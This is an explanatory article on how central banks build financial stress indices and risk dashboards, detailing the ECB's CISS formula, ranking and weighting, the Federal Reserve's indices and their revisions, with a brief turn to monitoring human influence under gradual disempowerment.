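# Financial stress indices and risk dashboards: how central banks combine them, and what that suggests for monitoring human influence

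## Systemic risk and the two kinds of monitoring tool

A financial stress index is a single number that summarises how much strain financial markets are under at a given moment. A risk dashboard is a set of indicators shown side by side, without an overall score. Central banks use both to monitor the whole financial system, and they built most of them after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Both support macroprudential policy, which is regulation aimed at keeping that system stable. Microprudential supervision, the older practice, examines banks and insurers one at a time.

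### Why one bank at a time was not enough

After the crisis, the European Union founded the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to fill a gap in the older practice. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which established the board, states that supervision had failed to anticipate system-wide trouble or stop excessive risk from accumulating. According to its preamble, this happened because supervisors paid too little attention to the links between finance and the wider economy, several authorities at different levels shared the job of analysing the whole system, and no mechanism ensured that warnings led to action.

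A group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), proposed the new body in a February 2009 report. It argued that system-wide oversight is pointless unless it changes how supervisors treat individual firms, and that supervising individual firms cannot keep the system stable if supervisors ignore what is happening across it.

If a bank has lost money and sells bonds to bring its debts back into proportion with its capital, its supervisor would approve. But if fifty banks do this in the same week, the price of the bonds falls, the bonds each bank still holds lose value, and each has to sell more. Economists call this a fire sale. Someone who reviewed each bank separately would find every decision sensible and could miss the danger.

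The preamble also repeats three criteria that the IMF and other international bodies gave the G20 in October 2009 for judging whether a firm or market matters to the system: its size, its substitutability (whether others could provide the same service if it failed) and its interconnectedness (which others would fail with it). A bank's own accounts show its size, but the other two criteria depend on other firms.

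### Systemic risk, vulnerability and stress

Systemic risk is the risk that financial instability spreads so widely that it damages growth and employment. *Measuring Systemic Financial Stress and its Risks for Growth* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2021), a paper on the stress index of the European Central Bank (ECB), defines it in similar terms. The slightly looser definition in European Union (EU) law covers any disruption of the financial system that could have serious consequences for the real economy and the EU's internal market. In 2019 the EU amended this definition to name the economies of individual member states as well as that of the Union. Both definitions depend on effects outside finance, so a stock market crash that doesn't affect output or jobs does not meet them.

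Supervisors then separate what sets a crisis off from what makes it bad. Adrian, Covitz and Liang (2014), in *Financial Stability Monitoring*, call the first a shock and the second a vulnerability, a slowly built weakness that would amplify a later shock. Their list of the main vulnerabilities runs as follows:

- leverage, which means borrowing relative to one's own capital;
- maturity transformation, which means funding long-term loans with money that lenders can soon withdraw;
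- interconnectedness;
- complexity;
- the pricing of risk.

They propose to track these in asset markets, banks, shadow banks (lenders outside the banking system) and the non-financial sector. They concentrate on vulnerabilities because shocks are difficult to prevent, while policy can address the amplifiers. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also separates shocks from vulnerabilities, but its reason is that shocks are inherently hard to predict, whereas supervisors can follow vulnerabilities as they build up or recede.

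Illing and Liu (2003), in *An Index of Financial Stress for Canada*, describe financial stress as the product of a vulnerable structure and an outside shock, and define it as the force that uncertainty and changing expectations of loss exert on people and firms. They treat stress as a continuum and call its extreme values crises. Stress rises when people expect larger losses, when the range of probable losses widens, or when people grow less confident about what that range is. Analysts can't observe any of this directly, but they can observe symptoms in market prices, such as volatile shares or a wider gap between the interest rates that risky and safe borrowers pay. Chavleishvili and Kremer describe systemic stress as systemic risk that has already materialised.

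The vulnerability that led to the crisis of 2007–08 took years to build. Arbatli and Johansen (2017), in *A Heatmap for Monitoring Systemic Risk in Norway*, summarise research that found an asset-price boom, mounting debt and large current account deficits in the United States before the crisis. Several papers treat the rapid rise in household debt as central. Later studies across many countries found that credit booms were the leading predictor of financial crises, and that crises following such booms cost more than others.

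Financial stress rose suddenly in August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas halted redemptions on three investment funds that held securities backed by American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). Strains in the mortgage market had been growing, and trade in these securities had largely dried up. *CISS* (Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca, 2012) dates the open systemic crisis from that moment. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the damage reached the world economy, and the weaker economy put more strain on the financial system. By early 2010 the turmoil had spread to European government debt.

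### Leading and coincident indicators

A leading indicator moves before an event and a coincident indicator moves with it, so which label fits depends on the event. Kliesen and Smith (2010) call the stress indices of the Federal Reserve Banks of St. Louis and Kansas City coincident because they measure developments as they occur, but add that rising stress can signal trouble ahead in the wider economy. The same index can therefore be a coincident indicator of financial stress and a leading indicator of recession. It is an imperfect guide to recessions. In the US data in *CISS of death* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2025), every recession coincided with elevated systemic stress, but some periods of elevated stress occurred without a recession.

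Vulnerability indicators lead by much more. A standard one is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. Arbatli and Johansen class it only as a leading indicator of stress, whereas bond spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) can lead stress or coincide with it. The gap is a bad gauge of present conditions because, as the ESRB (2026) explains in its indicator notes, a recession raises the ratio even when credit is stagnant. If credit stands at 150 and GDP falls from 100 to 95 with no new lending, the ratio rises from 150 to about 158 per cent, and an analyst who treated that as current information would mistake the recession for a lending boom.

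A low stress index is weak evidence that the financial system is safe. Arbatli and Johansen explain that the price of risk falls in an expansion, which encourages borrowing and pushes up asset prices. Spreads and volatility largely measure the price of risk, so a stress index tends to be low in the years when vulnerability is growing.

### One number or many, vulnerability or stress

These tools can combine their indicators into a single number or show them separately, and the indicators can measure either stress or vulnerability. All four combinations exist, at least in part. Discussions often treat these two choices as one, which is understandable because the best-known single numbers measure stress and the best-known heatmaps (grids that colour each indicator by its distance from a reference value) measure vulnerability.

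| | Vulnerability | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| **One number** | The ECB staff's cyclical systemic risk indicator (d-SRI) | The ECB's Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS) |
| **Many indicators** | Norges Bank's heatmap of 39 indicators | The price-based series on liquidity and market risk in the ESRB's dashboard |

The d-SRI is the tool that people most often forget. It combines measures of domestic credit, property markets, asset prices and external imbalances into one figure, which rises on average several years before a systemic crisis begins (Lang, Izzo and colleagues, *Anticipating the bust*). *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term* (Detken, Fahr and Lang, 2018) presents a similar index that also counts spillovers from other countries. Both are composite indices like the CISS, but they measure the build-up of systemic risk rather than current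 stress.

The bottom right cell is the least clear-cut. The ESRB's dashboard as a whole doesn't fit in any single cell, because its many entries include the credit-to-GDP gap and the CISS itself. But some of its sections track stress without combining the measures into an index, through series such as the premium banks charge to lend to each other and the share price volatility implied by option prices.

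The difference between the columns affects policy. Norway's central bank already had four vulnerability indicators for advising on the countercyclical capital buffer (extra capital that banks must hold while risk builds up). Wen (2015) built a stress index for Norway because the bank needed a different type of indicator to decide when to cut the buffer promptly in a market panic.

### Where the tools came from

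Stress indices predate the 2008 financial crisis. When Illing and Liu began their work at the Bank of Canada, economists mostly recorded only whether a financial crisis had occurred, and usually considered banks or currencies alone. A few commercial and academic measures came closer to an overall index, including a monthly one for the United States from the research firm Bank Credit Analyst. Models for predicting crises were based on research on developing countries and had not worked well for rich ones, which had too few crises to learn from. A continuous daily measure would give such models a better target.

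Illing and Liu asked the Bank's policy-makers and staff which events of the previous 25 years had been most stressful for Canada's financial system. They then built several candidate indices and judged each by how well it matched the answers. The preferred version combined 11 market variables, weighted by the size of the markets they came from. *An Index of Financial Stress for Canada* appeared as a working paper in June 2003 and in journal form in October 2006, less than a year before BNP Paribas closed its funds. Expert memory was a reasonable benchmark to start with, but any errors in the Bank's view of its own history would carry over into the index.

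Many institutions wanted a financial stress index after 2008. Money and Banking's *The Mythic Quest for Early Warnings* reports that a 2012 study for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research catalogued 31 such measures for the United States alone, and that four regional Federal Reserve Banks each publish their own. The survey *Disentangling diverse measures* found no agreement on which variables belong in a stress index, even though all of the indices in principle measure the same thing. The CISS was introduced in 2012, and by Chavleishvili and Kremer's count more than a dozen other authorities have since used its design as a blueprint, including Sweden's Riksbank and the People's Bank of China.

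The European risk dashboard originated in Article 3(2)(g) of the 2010 regulation, which gives the ESRB the task of working with the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to develop a shared set of numerical and qualitative indicators for identifying and measuring systemic risk. The regulation calls this set a "risk dashboard". The clause was still in the consolidated text of November 2025. It doesn't name any indicators or require an overall score. According to the preamble, the set should be broad because financial institutions and markets are so interconnected that monitoring has to draw on data about the wider economy as well as about individual firms.

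### What their makers say for them

Chavleishvili and Kremer accept that separate measures of stress are central to any supervisor's toolkit, but argue that there are now so many that it is hard to tell whether strain in one market is confined to that market or part of a system-wide problem. They address this with the CISS, which combines fifteen series into a single number between 0 and 1 and gives more weight to moments when several markets are under strain together.

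By contrast, Arbatli and Johansen argue that new risks can be highly complex and that often no single indicator will capture them. A broad set of indicators shows which sector a risk is coming from and is less likely to miss one that appears somewhere unexpected. They want to find the weaknesses that would predispose the system to a crisis, and do not claim to predict when one will happen.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the first is about stress and the second about vulnerability. In a systemic crisis, strain rises in many markets at once, so combining the measures into a single number loses relatively little information. Vulnerabilities build up at different times. In the Norwegian data, risk appetite and asset prices, especially property prices, tended to rise first, followed by household and company debt and bank leverage. An average taken midway through this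 sequence would combine high readings with low ones, and a supervisor who had only the average would not know whether to look at house prices or bank funding.

The d-SRI is a counterexample because it combines vulnerabilities into a single number. Lang and colleagues report that it warns of crises in euro area countries better than the credit-to-GDP gap does, which supports aggregation. But that comparison is with another single indicator, not a dashboard, and the total alone doesn't show where the risk lies.

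Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps as AI replaces their participation. People who worry about it face the same two choices. They can combine the evidence into one figure or report each sphere separately, and they can measure the conditions that would make a loss of influence likely or the influence that people have already lost.

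## How the ECB's stress index turns fifteen series into one number

Combining evidence into one figure means choosing the evidence, putting it on a common scale and deciding how much each item counts. Holló and colleagues documented these decisions in detail for the CISS, and one of them, Manfred Kremer, later revised several. The final step gives extra weight to simultaneous strain. They borrowed it from portfolio theory, the branch of finance that calculates the risk of a collection of assets.

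### The fifteen series

The index takes three series from each of five segments of the euro area's financial system. Together, these segments carry the main flows of money from savers to borrowers, so if all five stopped working at once, borrowers would probably have no other major source of finance. The weights below come from the August 2012 version of the paper.

| Segment | Weight | Series |
|---|---|---|
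| Money market | 0.19 | Volatility of the three-month Euribor (a rate at which banks lend to each other); gap between Euribor and the yield on French Treasury bills; banks' overnight borrowing from central banks through the marginal lending facility |
| Bond market | 0.22 | Volatility of German ten-year government bonds; yield gap between A-rated non-financial companies and governments; ten-year interest rate swap spread |
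| Equity market | 0.14 | Volatility of non-financial shares; their fall from a two-year peak; correlation between shares and government bonds |
| Financial intermediaries | 0.25 | Volatility of bank shares beyond that of the whole market; yield gap between A-rated financial and non-financial companies; fall of financial shares from their peak, combined with their valuation |
| Foreign exchange | 0.20 | Volatility of the euro against the dollar, the yen and the pound |

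Volatility here is the average size of a week's daily movements, whether up or down. The fall from the peak compares a share index with its highest value in the past two years, so an index that peaked at 120 and is now at 90 has a loss of 0.25. For financial firms, Holló and colleagues combined this loss with the ratio of book value to share price, because the same loss puts more strain on a bank whose valuation is already low. The share–bond series rises when the two prices move in opposite directions more than usual, as happens when investors flee from shares into government debt.

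The designers wanted to monitor stress in real time, so they accepted only series that appear daily or weekly with a delay of no more than a day. The series also had to represent broad markets and go back far enough to include several episodes of stress. The three series in each segment were supposed to complement each other and agree perfectly only in extreme conditions.

Under these rules, fourteen of the fifteen series come from market prices. The exception is banks' overnight borrowing from central banks. Trouble that has not yet affected prices, such as bad loans that a bank still carries at full value, therefore has little effect on the index. Prices also reflect any rescue measures already under way. Chavleishvili and Kremer acknowledge that stress indices arguably measure only the strain that remains after policy intervention, so the same reading can occur with very different amounts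 of official support.

### Replacing values with ranks

An interest rate gap in percentage points and a fractional loss on shares can't simply be added up. Holló and colleagues replaced each observation with its relative rank in the history of its own series:

z = r / n

Here n is the number of observations so far, and r is the number that are no higher than the current one. If a bond spread is at least as wide as in 780 of the 1,000 weeks observed, it gets the value 0.78. A new high gets the value 1. Tied observations each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. The function that assigns these values is the empirical cumulative distribution function.

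The more common method is to standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Designers then average the results or use principal components, a technique that extracts the movement the series share. Holló and colleagues objected that standardising implicitly assumes a normal distribution, which many stress measures clearly don't have. A long crisis adds many extreme values, which change the mean and standard deviation and can make earlier episodes look much milder than they did at the time. They call this the event reclassification problem.

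Chavleishvili and Kremer illustrated the problem with the TED spread, the gap between the rate on American interbank loans and the yield on Treasury bills. They treated January 2002 to December 2011 as the full sample. When they standardised each observation using only the data available at the time, the series had several peaks before the global financial crisis, but most of those peaks almost disappeared when they used the mean and standard deviation of all ten years. The observations' ranks changed much less between the two calculations.

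But ranks discard information. Suppose a spread reaches a record of two percentage points and then doubles to four. Both observations have the value 1, so that series can't raise the index further as the crisis gets worse. Holló and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for robustness. Chavleishvili and Kremer report some evidence against that choice in a footnote. Illing and Liu had compared the two methods in their Canadian work, and their indices built from standardised series matched crisis events better than those built from ranks. However, that test judged how well an index fits past crises, while the case for ranks is mostly that they keep old readings stable as new data arrive.

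Holló and colleagues ranked all observations up to 4 January 2002 together as a starting point, then ranked each later one against only the data available by its date. The history used for the ranking therefore grows by one observation a week. At the start of 2002, the longest series had 1,149 weekly observations and the shortest had 157. A rank of 0.9 meant less in a short series because there were few earlier episodes to compare with.

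The value of each segment, s, is the plain average of its three ranks. If the foreign exchange series have ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the segment's value is 0.8.

### Combining the segments

The last step is a single formula:

CISS = (w∘s) C (w∘s)′

- w is the list of five weights, which add up to 1.
- s is the list of five segment values for the week.
- The symbol ∘ means that each weight multiplies its own segment's value, which gives five weighted values.
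- C is a five-by-five table of correlations between the segments, with 1 in every diagonal cell because each segment is perfectly correlated with itself.
- The mark ′ turns the row of weighted values into a column so that the multiplication yields one number.

The formula multiplies each segment's weighted value by the weighted value of every segment, including itself, and by the correlation between the two segments, then adds up the results. Of the 25 products, five pair a segment with itself and the other twenty pair two different segments.

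Investors use the same formula for the variance of a portfolio's return, where w holds the share of money in each asset, s the standard deviation of each asset's return, and C the correlations between returns. Two risky assets that rise and fall independently make a safer portfolio than two that fall together, because a loss on one often comes without a loss on the other. Holló and colleagues apply this reasoning to stress. If the bond market is under strain while the others are calm, borrowers can borrow elsewhere, and the index stays low. The CISS isn't itself a variance, though, because each segment value measures a level of stress rather than the spread of a return.

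The correlations change every week. Holló and colleagues calculate them from an exponentially weighted moving average, in which older observations count for less and less. For segments i and j the covariance in week t is

σᵢⱼ,ₜ = 0.93 σᵢⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + 0.07 (sᵢ,ₜ − 0.5)(sⱼ,ₜ − 0.5)

They update the variances in the same way, then calculate the correlation by dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances. The decay factor of 0.93 means that an observation's weight halves after nearly ten weeks. The designers also tried 0.89, which produced wider swings and sharper spikes, and 0.97, which produced a smoother line, but the same episodes stood out.

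This correlation uses deviations from the fixed midpoint of 0.5, whereas an ordinary correlation uses deviations from the sample average. Two segments that both stay well above the midpoint for months, or both stay well below it, will therefore have a correlation close to 1 even if neither moves. In effect, C shows whether segments have recently been on the same side of their historical midpoint.

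### A worked example

Suppose all five segments stand at 0.8. Multiplied by the weights in the table, they become 0.152, 0.176, 0.112, 0.200 and 0.160, which add up to 0.8.

With average stress at 0.8 in all three cases, the index depends on the correlations. If every correlation is 1, the index is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. If every correlation is 0, the twenty products between different segments drop out, and the five remaining squares add up to about 0.13. If every correlation is 0.5, the index is halfway between those figures, at about 0.39.

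| Segment values | Correlations of 1 | Correlations of 0.5 | Correlations of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Intermediaries at 0.8, the others at 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Intermediaries at 0.8, the others at 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the bottom row, the correlations make no difference because every product between different segments contains a zero. The middle row is closer to a real case of isolated strain, but its correlations would not stay at 1 or 0.5. If intermediaries stayed above the midpoint and the other four segments below it, the correlation between intermediaries and each of the others would move towards −1, while the other four would become almost perfectly correlated with each other. The index would approach (0.20 − 0.15)², or 0.0025.

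That result is strange because the same formula gives 0.04 when all five segments are at 0.2 with correlations of 1, so severe and lasting strain among banks and insurers would have lowered the index. Real data are noisier, and Holló and colleagues report that the correlations are mostly moderate and varied. Still, the limiting case shows how heavily the formula discounts stress confined to one segment. This suits an index of system-wide stress, but a supervisor who wants to know about the banks has to look at their segment separately.

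The designers partly remedy this by splitting the CISS into a contribution from each segment and a deduction for imperfect correlation. The contributions add up to the square of the weighted average, which is the highest value the index can take for given segment values. Chavleishvili and Kremer call the deduction the correlation discount and note that the ESRB's dashboard regularly shows this breakdown. In the euro area data, the discount nearly disappeared around 2005, when stress was very low everywhere, and again after Lehman Brothers failed, when stress was very high.

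Because the formula squares the level of stress, the index makes stress in calm periods look lower than it is. In *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, Danielsson quotes a value of 0.0518 for August 2017, close to the historical low. With correlations of 0.5 and equal stress in every segment, that corresponds to segment values of about 0.29, so the underlying series were on average higher than in about 29 per cent of their history. Squaring also means that, if the correlations stay the same, the index doubles when segment values rise by only about 41 per cent.

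### Where the weights came from

Holló and colleagues wanted to weight each segment by how much its stress damages the economy, rather than by market size as Illing and Liu had done. They measured the damage by the effect on industrial production, using two methods and taking four estimates from each.

One method of weighting the five segments used vector autoregressions, models in which each variable depends on its own past values and those of the other variables. Each model used monthly data on industrial production and one segment's stress value. Each model gave the response of production to a one-unit shock in stress, summed over 24 months. A segment's weight was its share of the total response for all five. The method had four versions, which differed in whether the data began in 1987 or 1999 and whether production entered as a level or an annual change.

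Such a model estimates average effects, but financial crises are rare events with unusually large losses. Holló and colleagues therefore also used quantile regression, which can estimate the effect of stress on bad outcomes separately from its effect on typical ones. The harm was greatest when production was growing slowest. Around the median, the effect was very small and not statistically significant. They calculated weights from the 5th to the 30th percentile of production, again in four versions, then averaged all eight sets of weights and rounded the result.

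These estimates support the choice of segments better than they support the exact weights. Each regression included only one segment, and stress in one market usually comes with stress in others, so the estimate for bonds will include some of the harm from stress in banks. When Holló and colleagues also ran regressions with all five segments together, each segment kept some explanatory power, particularly for the worst outcomes. This is a reason to include all five, but it doesn't show that intermediaries should count for 0.25 and equities for 0.14.

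The exact weights rarely matter much. Holló and colleagues found that other sets of weights estimated from industrial production changed the index only slightly. In the example with all segments at 0.8 and correlations of 0.5, equal weights of 0.2 give an index of 0.384 instead of 0.386. The weights matter more when strain is confined to one market. A value of 0.8 for intermediaries alone gives an index of 0.04, while the same value for equities alone gives less than a third of that.

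The weights in the table above may not reproduce the ECB's published figures. The bank's web page on the data, *Composite indicator of systemic stress (CISS)*, lists a weekly CISS and a daily "New CISS". For the weekly series, it refers to the March 2012 working paper by Holló and colleagues, not to the August version that the table's weights come from, and it doesn't list any weights itself. The ESRB's *Methodological Annex* (2026) does the same. The daily series weights all its indicators equally, so the August weights certainly don't apply to it.

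### How stable the index is, and how arbitrary

A monitoring tool is of limited use if new data change its past values. To check whether this happens to the index, Holló and colleagues extended it back to 1987 and calculated it in two ways. In one version, starting in January 1990, they ranked each observation only against earlier data, as a user at the time would have had to. In the other, they ranked every observation against the full sample up to June 2011. The two versions differed by 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.022.

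The largest gap was 0.076, in February 2008. The date makes sense because conditions that month were extreme compared with earlier years, but less so once the sample included the autumn of 2008. A gap of that size would not make a crisis look like a calm period, but it occurred during a crisis, when users depend on the index most.

The test covers only the ranking. Holló and colleagues used the same weights throughout, and nobody in 1995 or 2003 had those weights or this list of fifteen series. The real-time version therefore shows the values the finished index would have had in those years, which is an easier test than having someone design an index in 1995.

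Holló and colleagues write that building an index like theirs involves "many arbitrary and subjective choices". No theoretical model of systemic risk determined which series to use, or how to transform and weight them, and they describe the selection of series in particular as largely arbitrary. Crises are also rare, so a typical sample contains only a few. That leaves very little data for testing these choices, which makes it hard to say whether one index is better than another.

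Holló and colleagues argue against relying too much on an expert survey like Illing and Liu's. Such a survey requires experts to know in advance what the index should find and, with weekly data, when each episode began and ended. Lists of famous events also leave out stress that builds up through many small pieces of bad news, as it did when technology shares fell after 2000. They preferred to check informally whether the peaks of the CISS coincided with known crises. That is a weak test, since almost any peak in a financial series has some bad news near it, but they are right that a formal test against a survey would give expert opinion more weight than it deserves.

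### The daily version

Chavleishvili and Kremer presented a revised index in their 2021 paper and again in *CISS of death* in 2025. The revised index keeps the ranks and the portfolio formula, but the 2021 paper lists several changes.

The new version is daily, which required a different measure of volatility. The old index averaged the daily movements within a week, whereas the new one uses a moving average of squared daily changes that gives recent days the most weight. The set of series also changed somewhat, to make the euro area and American indices more alike. Both indices now go back further, the euro area one to 1980 and the American one to 1973.

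Chavleishvili and Kremer drop the weights estimated from industrial production, which they say people often perceived as arbitrary, and give every indicator the same weight. Equal weights are also a choice, but they are easier to explain and don't depend on a regression that someone else might have specified differently.

The revision also removes an inconsistency in the original. By taking a plain average of three ranks, Holló and colleagues had treated the series within each segment as perfectly correlated, although they had picked them to provide complementary information. They knew this and defended it on practical grounds. Correlation weights at both levels would have smoothed the index too much, and for some countries and periods a segment has only one or two usable series. The daily version has no segment averages. It combines all fifteen ranks at once in a fifteen-by-fifteen table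 of correlations:

CISS = (1/15²) × the sum of zᵢ zⱼ ρᵢⱼ over all 225 pairs

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the ranks of two indicators and ρᵢⱼ is their correlation. Chavleishvili and Kremer say the product of the ranks measures extremeness and the correlation measures co-dependence, and they define systemic stress as requiring both. Indicators can be highly correlated because they are all low, but then the products of their ranks keep the index low.

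The correlations now respond much faster. The decay factor is 0.85 per day, so an observation's weight halves in just over four trading days, compared with nearly ten weeks in the original. Chavleishvili and Kremer chose this value to get fairly smooth correlations in normal times and quick changes in a crisis. In the US data for 28 February 2020, the indicators were spread over almost the whole range from low to high. By 31 March, all but one were close to their historical maximum and strongly correlated. The exception was based on the price-to-book ratio of non-financial companies.

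Because of these changes, weekly and daily readings are not comparable. If all fifteen indicators stand at 0.8, both versions give 0.64 when every correlation is 1. When the correlations in the table are 0.5, the daily version gives about 0.34 and the weekly one 0.39. When they are 0, the daily version gives 0.04 and the weekly one 0.13. The results differ because an indicator's correlation with itself is always 1, and these self-pairings make up a smaller share of the daily version's larger table.

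The ECB still updates both series, the weekly one every Monday and the daily one with the previous day's data. It publishes the daily version for the euro area, the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The ESRB's annex of June 2026 still describes the version with five segments.

### Testing whether stress is abnormal

An index between 0 and 1 has no built-in threshold for concern. A common rule is to call stress severe when an index exceeds its historical average by one or more standard deviations. Holló and colleagues criticised this rule because it assumes a normal distribution, which the CISS doesn't have, and because the choice of how many standard deviations to use is subjective.

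Chavleishvili and Kremer treat the question as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that today's reading belongs to a period of low stress, and a reading above some critical value leads them to reject it. To find that value they use a bootstrap, a method that creates artificial samples by drawing at random from the real one. In the 2021 paper they apply it to American data as follows:

1. They choose a period that they judge to be normal, from 1 January 1992 to 29 December 2006.
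2. For each day in that period they calculate the products zᵢ zⱼ ρᵢⱼ for all pairs of indicators and subtract the day's index, which is the average of those products. The remainders show how much the pairs differ from one another.
3. They draw many new sets of remainders at random, add the day's index back and take the average of each set. This yields many simulated values of the index for that day.
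4. They find the level that only 1 per cent of the day's simulated values exceed, and average this level over all days in the period.

The critical value is 0.123. With thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent in place of 1 per cent, it is 0.115 and 0.111.

They offer some evidence, which they present as tentative, that the critical value matters for the economy. When they plotted the American index against economic growth two months later, higher stress went with lower growth in months above the critical value, but there was no pattern in months below it.

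Each day's simulated values cluster around that day's actual reading, so each critical value is roughly the average reading for the whole period plus a margin for random variation among the pairs. This is why the three critical values are so close together. The label "1 per cent" therefore does not mean that only 1 per cent of normal days had readings above 0.123, and many days could lie above all three values. The supposedly normal period includes the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Chavleishvili and Kremer list among the events behind the index's most pronounced spikes.

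The margin is probably also too narrow, because the procedure assumes that the remainders are independent. Each indicator appears in many pairs, so when bond volatility is high, most of the products that contain it tend to be high too. Random draws break up these groups and make the index look more stable than it is.

The fixed midpoint can also push the index above the critical value when no market is under unusual strain. If all fifteen indicators stood steadily at 0.4, slightly below the middle of their historical range, their correlations would approach 1 and the index would approach 0.16, which is above the critical value. Markets are seldom so uniform, but a reading just above the critical value is still weak evidence of trouble. The test is much more useful for readings of 0.4 or 0.5, which can't occur unless the average rank is above 0.6.

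## How the Federal Reserve's stress indices are built and revised

Three of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks, those of St. Louis, Kansas City and Chicago, each publish a stress index, and the Federal Reserve System has no single official one. The Cleveland bank withdrew a fourth after finding errors in it. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR) also publishes a stress index, which is a useful comparison because it relies on similar statistics and its past values never change.

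### Inputs, frequency and the meaning of zero

The St. Louis Fed's index combines 18 weekly series. *St. Louis Fed Financial Stress Index (STLFSI4)*, a page in the bank's public database, FRED, divides them into seven interest rates, six yield spreads and five other indicators. *The KCFSI suggests financial stress decreased modestly in November* (2025), a Kansas City Fed press release, lists 11 variables for that bank's monthly index. Seven are yield spreads, such as the gap between the yields on medium-grade and top-grade corporate bonds. The other four measure how asset prices behave, for example how far the returns on different bank shares diverge.

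The Chicago Fed's *National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI)* is much larger, with 105 measures of money markets, debt and equity markets, and the traditional and shadow banking systems. The OFR index covers more of the world, with 33 daily indicators from the United States, other advanced economies and emerging markets (Monin, *The OFR Financial Stress Index*, 2019).

| | St. Louis | Kansas City | Chicago | OFR (Treasury) |
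|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | 18 | 11 | 105 | 33 |
| **Frequency** | Weekly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |
| **Method** | Principal component analysis | Principal component analysis | Dynamic factor model | Dynamic factor model |
| **Zero** | Average since late 1993 | Average since February 1990 | Average since 1971 | Weighted inputs at their average to date |

Zero therefore means average stress rather than no stress, and each index averages over different years. Kansas City and Chicago also scale their indices to a standard deviation of 1, so a reading of −0.5 is half a standard deviation below average. The OFR compares each day's data only with earlier data, so its readings need not average zero over a longer period, and from January 2000 to August 2017 they averaged 0.76.

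### Stress and financial conditions

Chicago's index measures financial conditions, or how easily households, firms and governments can get finance. Monin explains that a conditions index is about the link between finance and the wider economy, while a stress index is about trouble in the financial system itself, whether or not it affects output. Stress indices almost always use market prices, but conditions indices also include quantities, such as trading volumes and outstanding debt.

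Financial conditions can tighten without any market breaking down, as when a central bank raises interest rates and lenders respond in an orderly way. Conditions also depend on the state of the economy, so the Chicago Fed publishes an adjusted index that first removes the effects of economic activity and inflation from each indicator. A positive adjusted reading means conditions are tighter than usual for the current levels of activity and inflation.

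The two types overlap heavily. *Diagnosing the Financial System* (2012) used the Chicago index as both a current and a leading indicator of financial stress. Monin also defines stress more loosely than Chavleishvili and Kremer do. He counts any disruption to the normal working of financial markets, even if it affects only some of them.

### How principal component analysis sets the weights

In principal component analysis, the analyst first standardises the past values of each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the series that varies most over the sample. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce a larger variance. This sum, the first principal component, captures more of the series' common movement than any other single weighted sum. If the designers chose series that all react to stress,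 they can reasonably interpret that common movement as stress.

Take two standardised series, x and y, with a correlation of 0.6 and weights a and b. The variance of their weighted sum is

a² + b² + 2ab × 0.6 = 1 + 1.2ab

The variance is largest, at 1.6, when a and b are both about 0.71, which makes ab equal to 0.5. The two series have a total variance of 2, so the first component explains 80 per cent of it. The difference between the two series accounts for the other 20 per cent.

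Two positively correlated series always get equal weights. With three, the weights depend on how closely each series follows the others. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and C has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them, A and B each get a weight of about 0.67 and C gets about 0.30. C counts for less than half as much as A even if a collapse in C's market would do more damage, because the method uses no information about damage. Holló and colleagues, by contrast, estimated their original weights for the CISS from the effect on industrial production.

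Once the weights are set, users can trace any change in the index to its inputs. The Kansas City Fed reported that its index fell from −0.56 in October 2025 to −0.75 in November. Returns on different bank shares had become more alike, which accounted for 0.17 of the 0.19-point fall.

The dynamic factor model extends this method to series that begin on different dates or appear at different frequencies. Monin writes the OFR's version as

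Xᵢₛ = wᵢ fₛ + eᵢₛ

Here Xᵢₛ is the standardised value of series i on day s, and fₛ is the unobserved common factor. The weight wᵢ measures how strongly the series responds to that factor, and eᵢₛ is the part of the series that the factor doesn't explain. The OFR chooses the weights and factor values that minimise the sum of the squared eᵢₛ, skipping missing observations. If none are missing, the result is the ordinary first principal component. On 31 December 2018, the VIX, a measure of expected share volatility, was 0.790 standard deviations above its average to date. With a weight of 0.254, it added 0.201 to the index, which stood at 0.268.

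All these weights reflect correlations over the whole sample, whereas the CISS uses correlations that change over time. A spread two standard deviations above its mean adds the same amount to a principal component index whether other markets are calm or in turmoil, but it adds more to the CISS if other indicators are also high and have recently moved with it. The OFR recalculates its weights every day, but it uses the entire history so far, so a few unusual weeks change them very little.

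### Four versions of the St. Louis index

The St. Louis Fed has replaced its index three times since publishing it in March 2010. The original fell below zero in mid-2010 and stayed there for almost a decade. Amburgey, Bokun and colleagues (2020), in *The St. Louis Fed's Financial Stress Index, Version 2.0*, concluded that the index was missing some episodes of stress. It used the levels of interest rates and share prices, and over the sample period rates had mostly fallen while share prices had risen. These long trends biased the calculation. Version 2.0, introduced on 26 March 2020, uses daily changes in rates and share prices instead.

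A post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog gives two examples of how the original and revised stress indices differ. After Standard & Poor's downgraded American government debt in August 2011, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 2,000 points in two weeks. The original stress index stayed below zero, the level that represents average stress, while the revised one reached 1.2. In the week ending 20 March 2020, as markets plunged at the start of the pandemic, the original index, which was the one published at the time, stood at −0.1, and the revised one at about 5.8.

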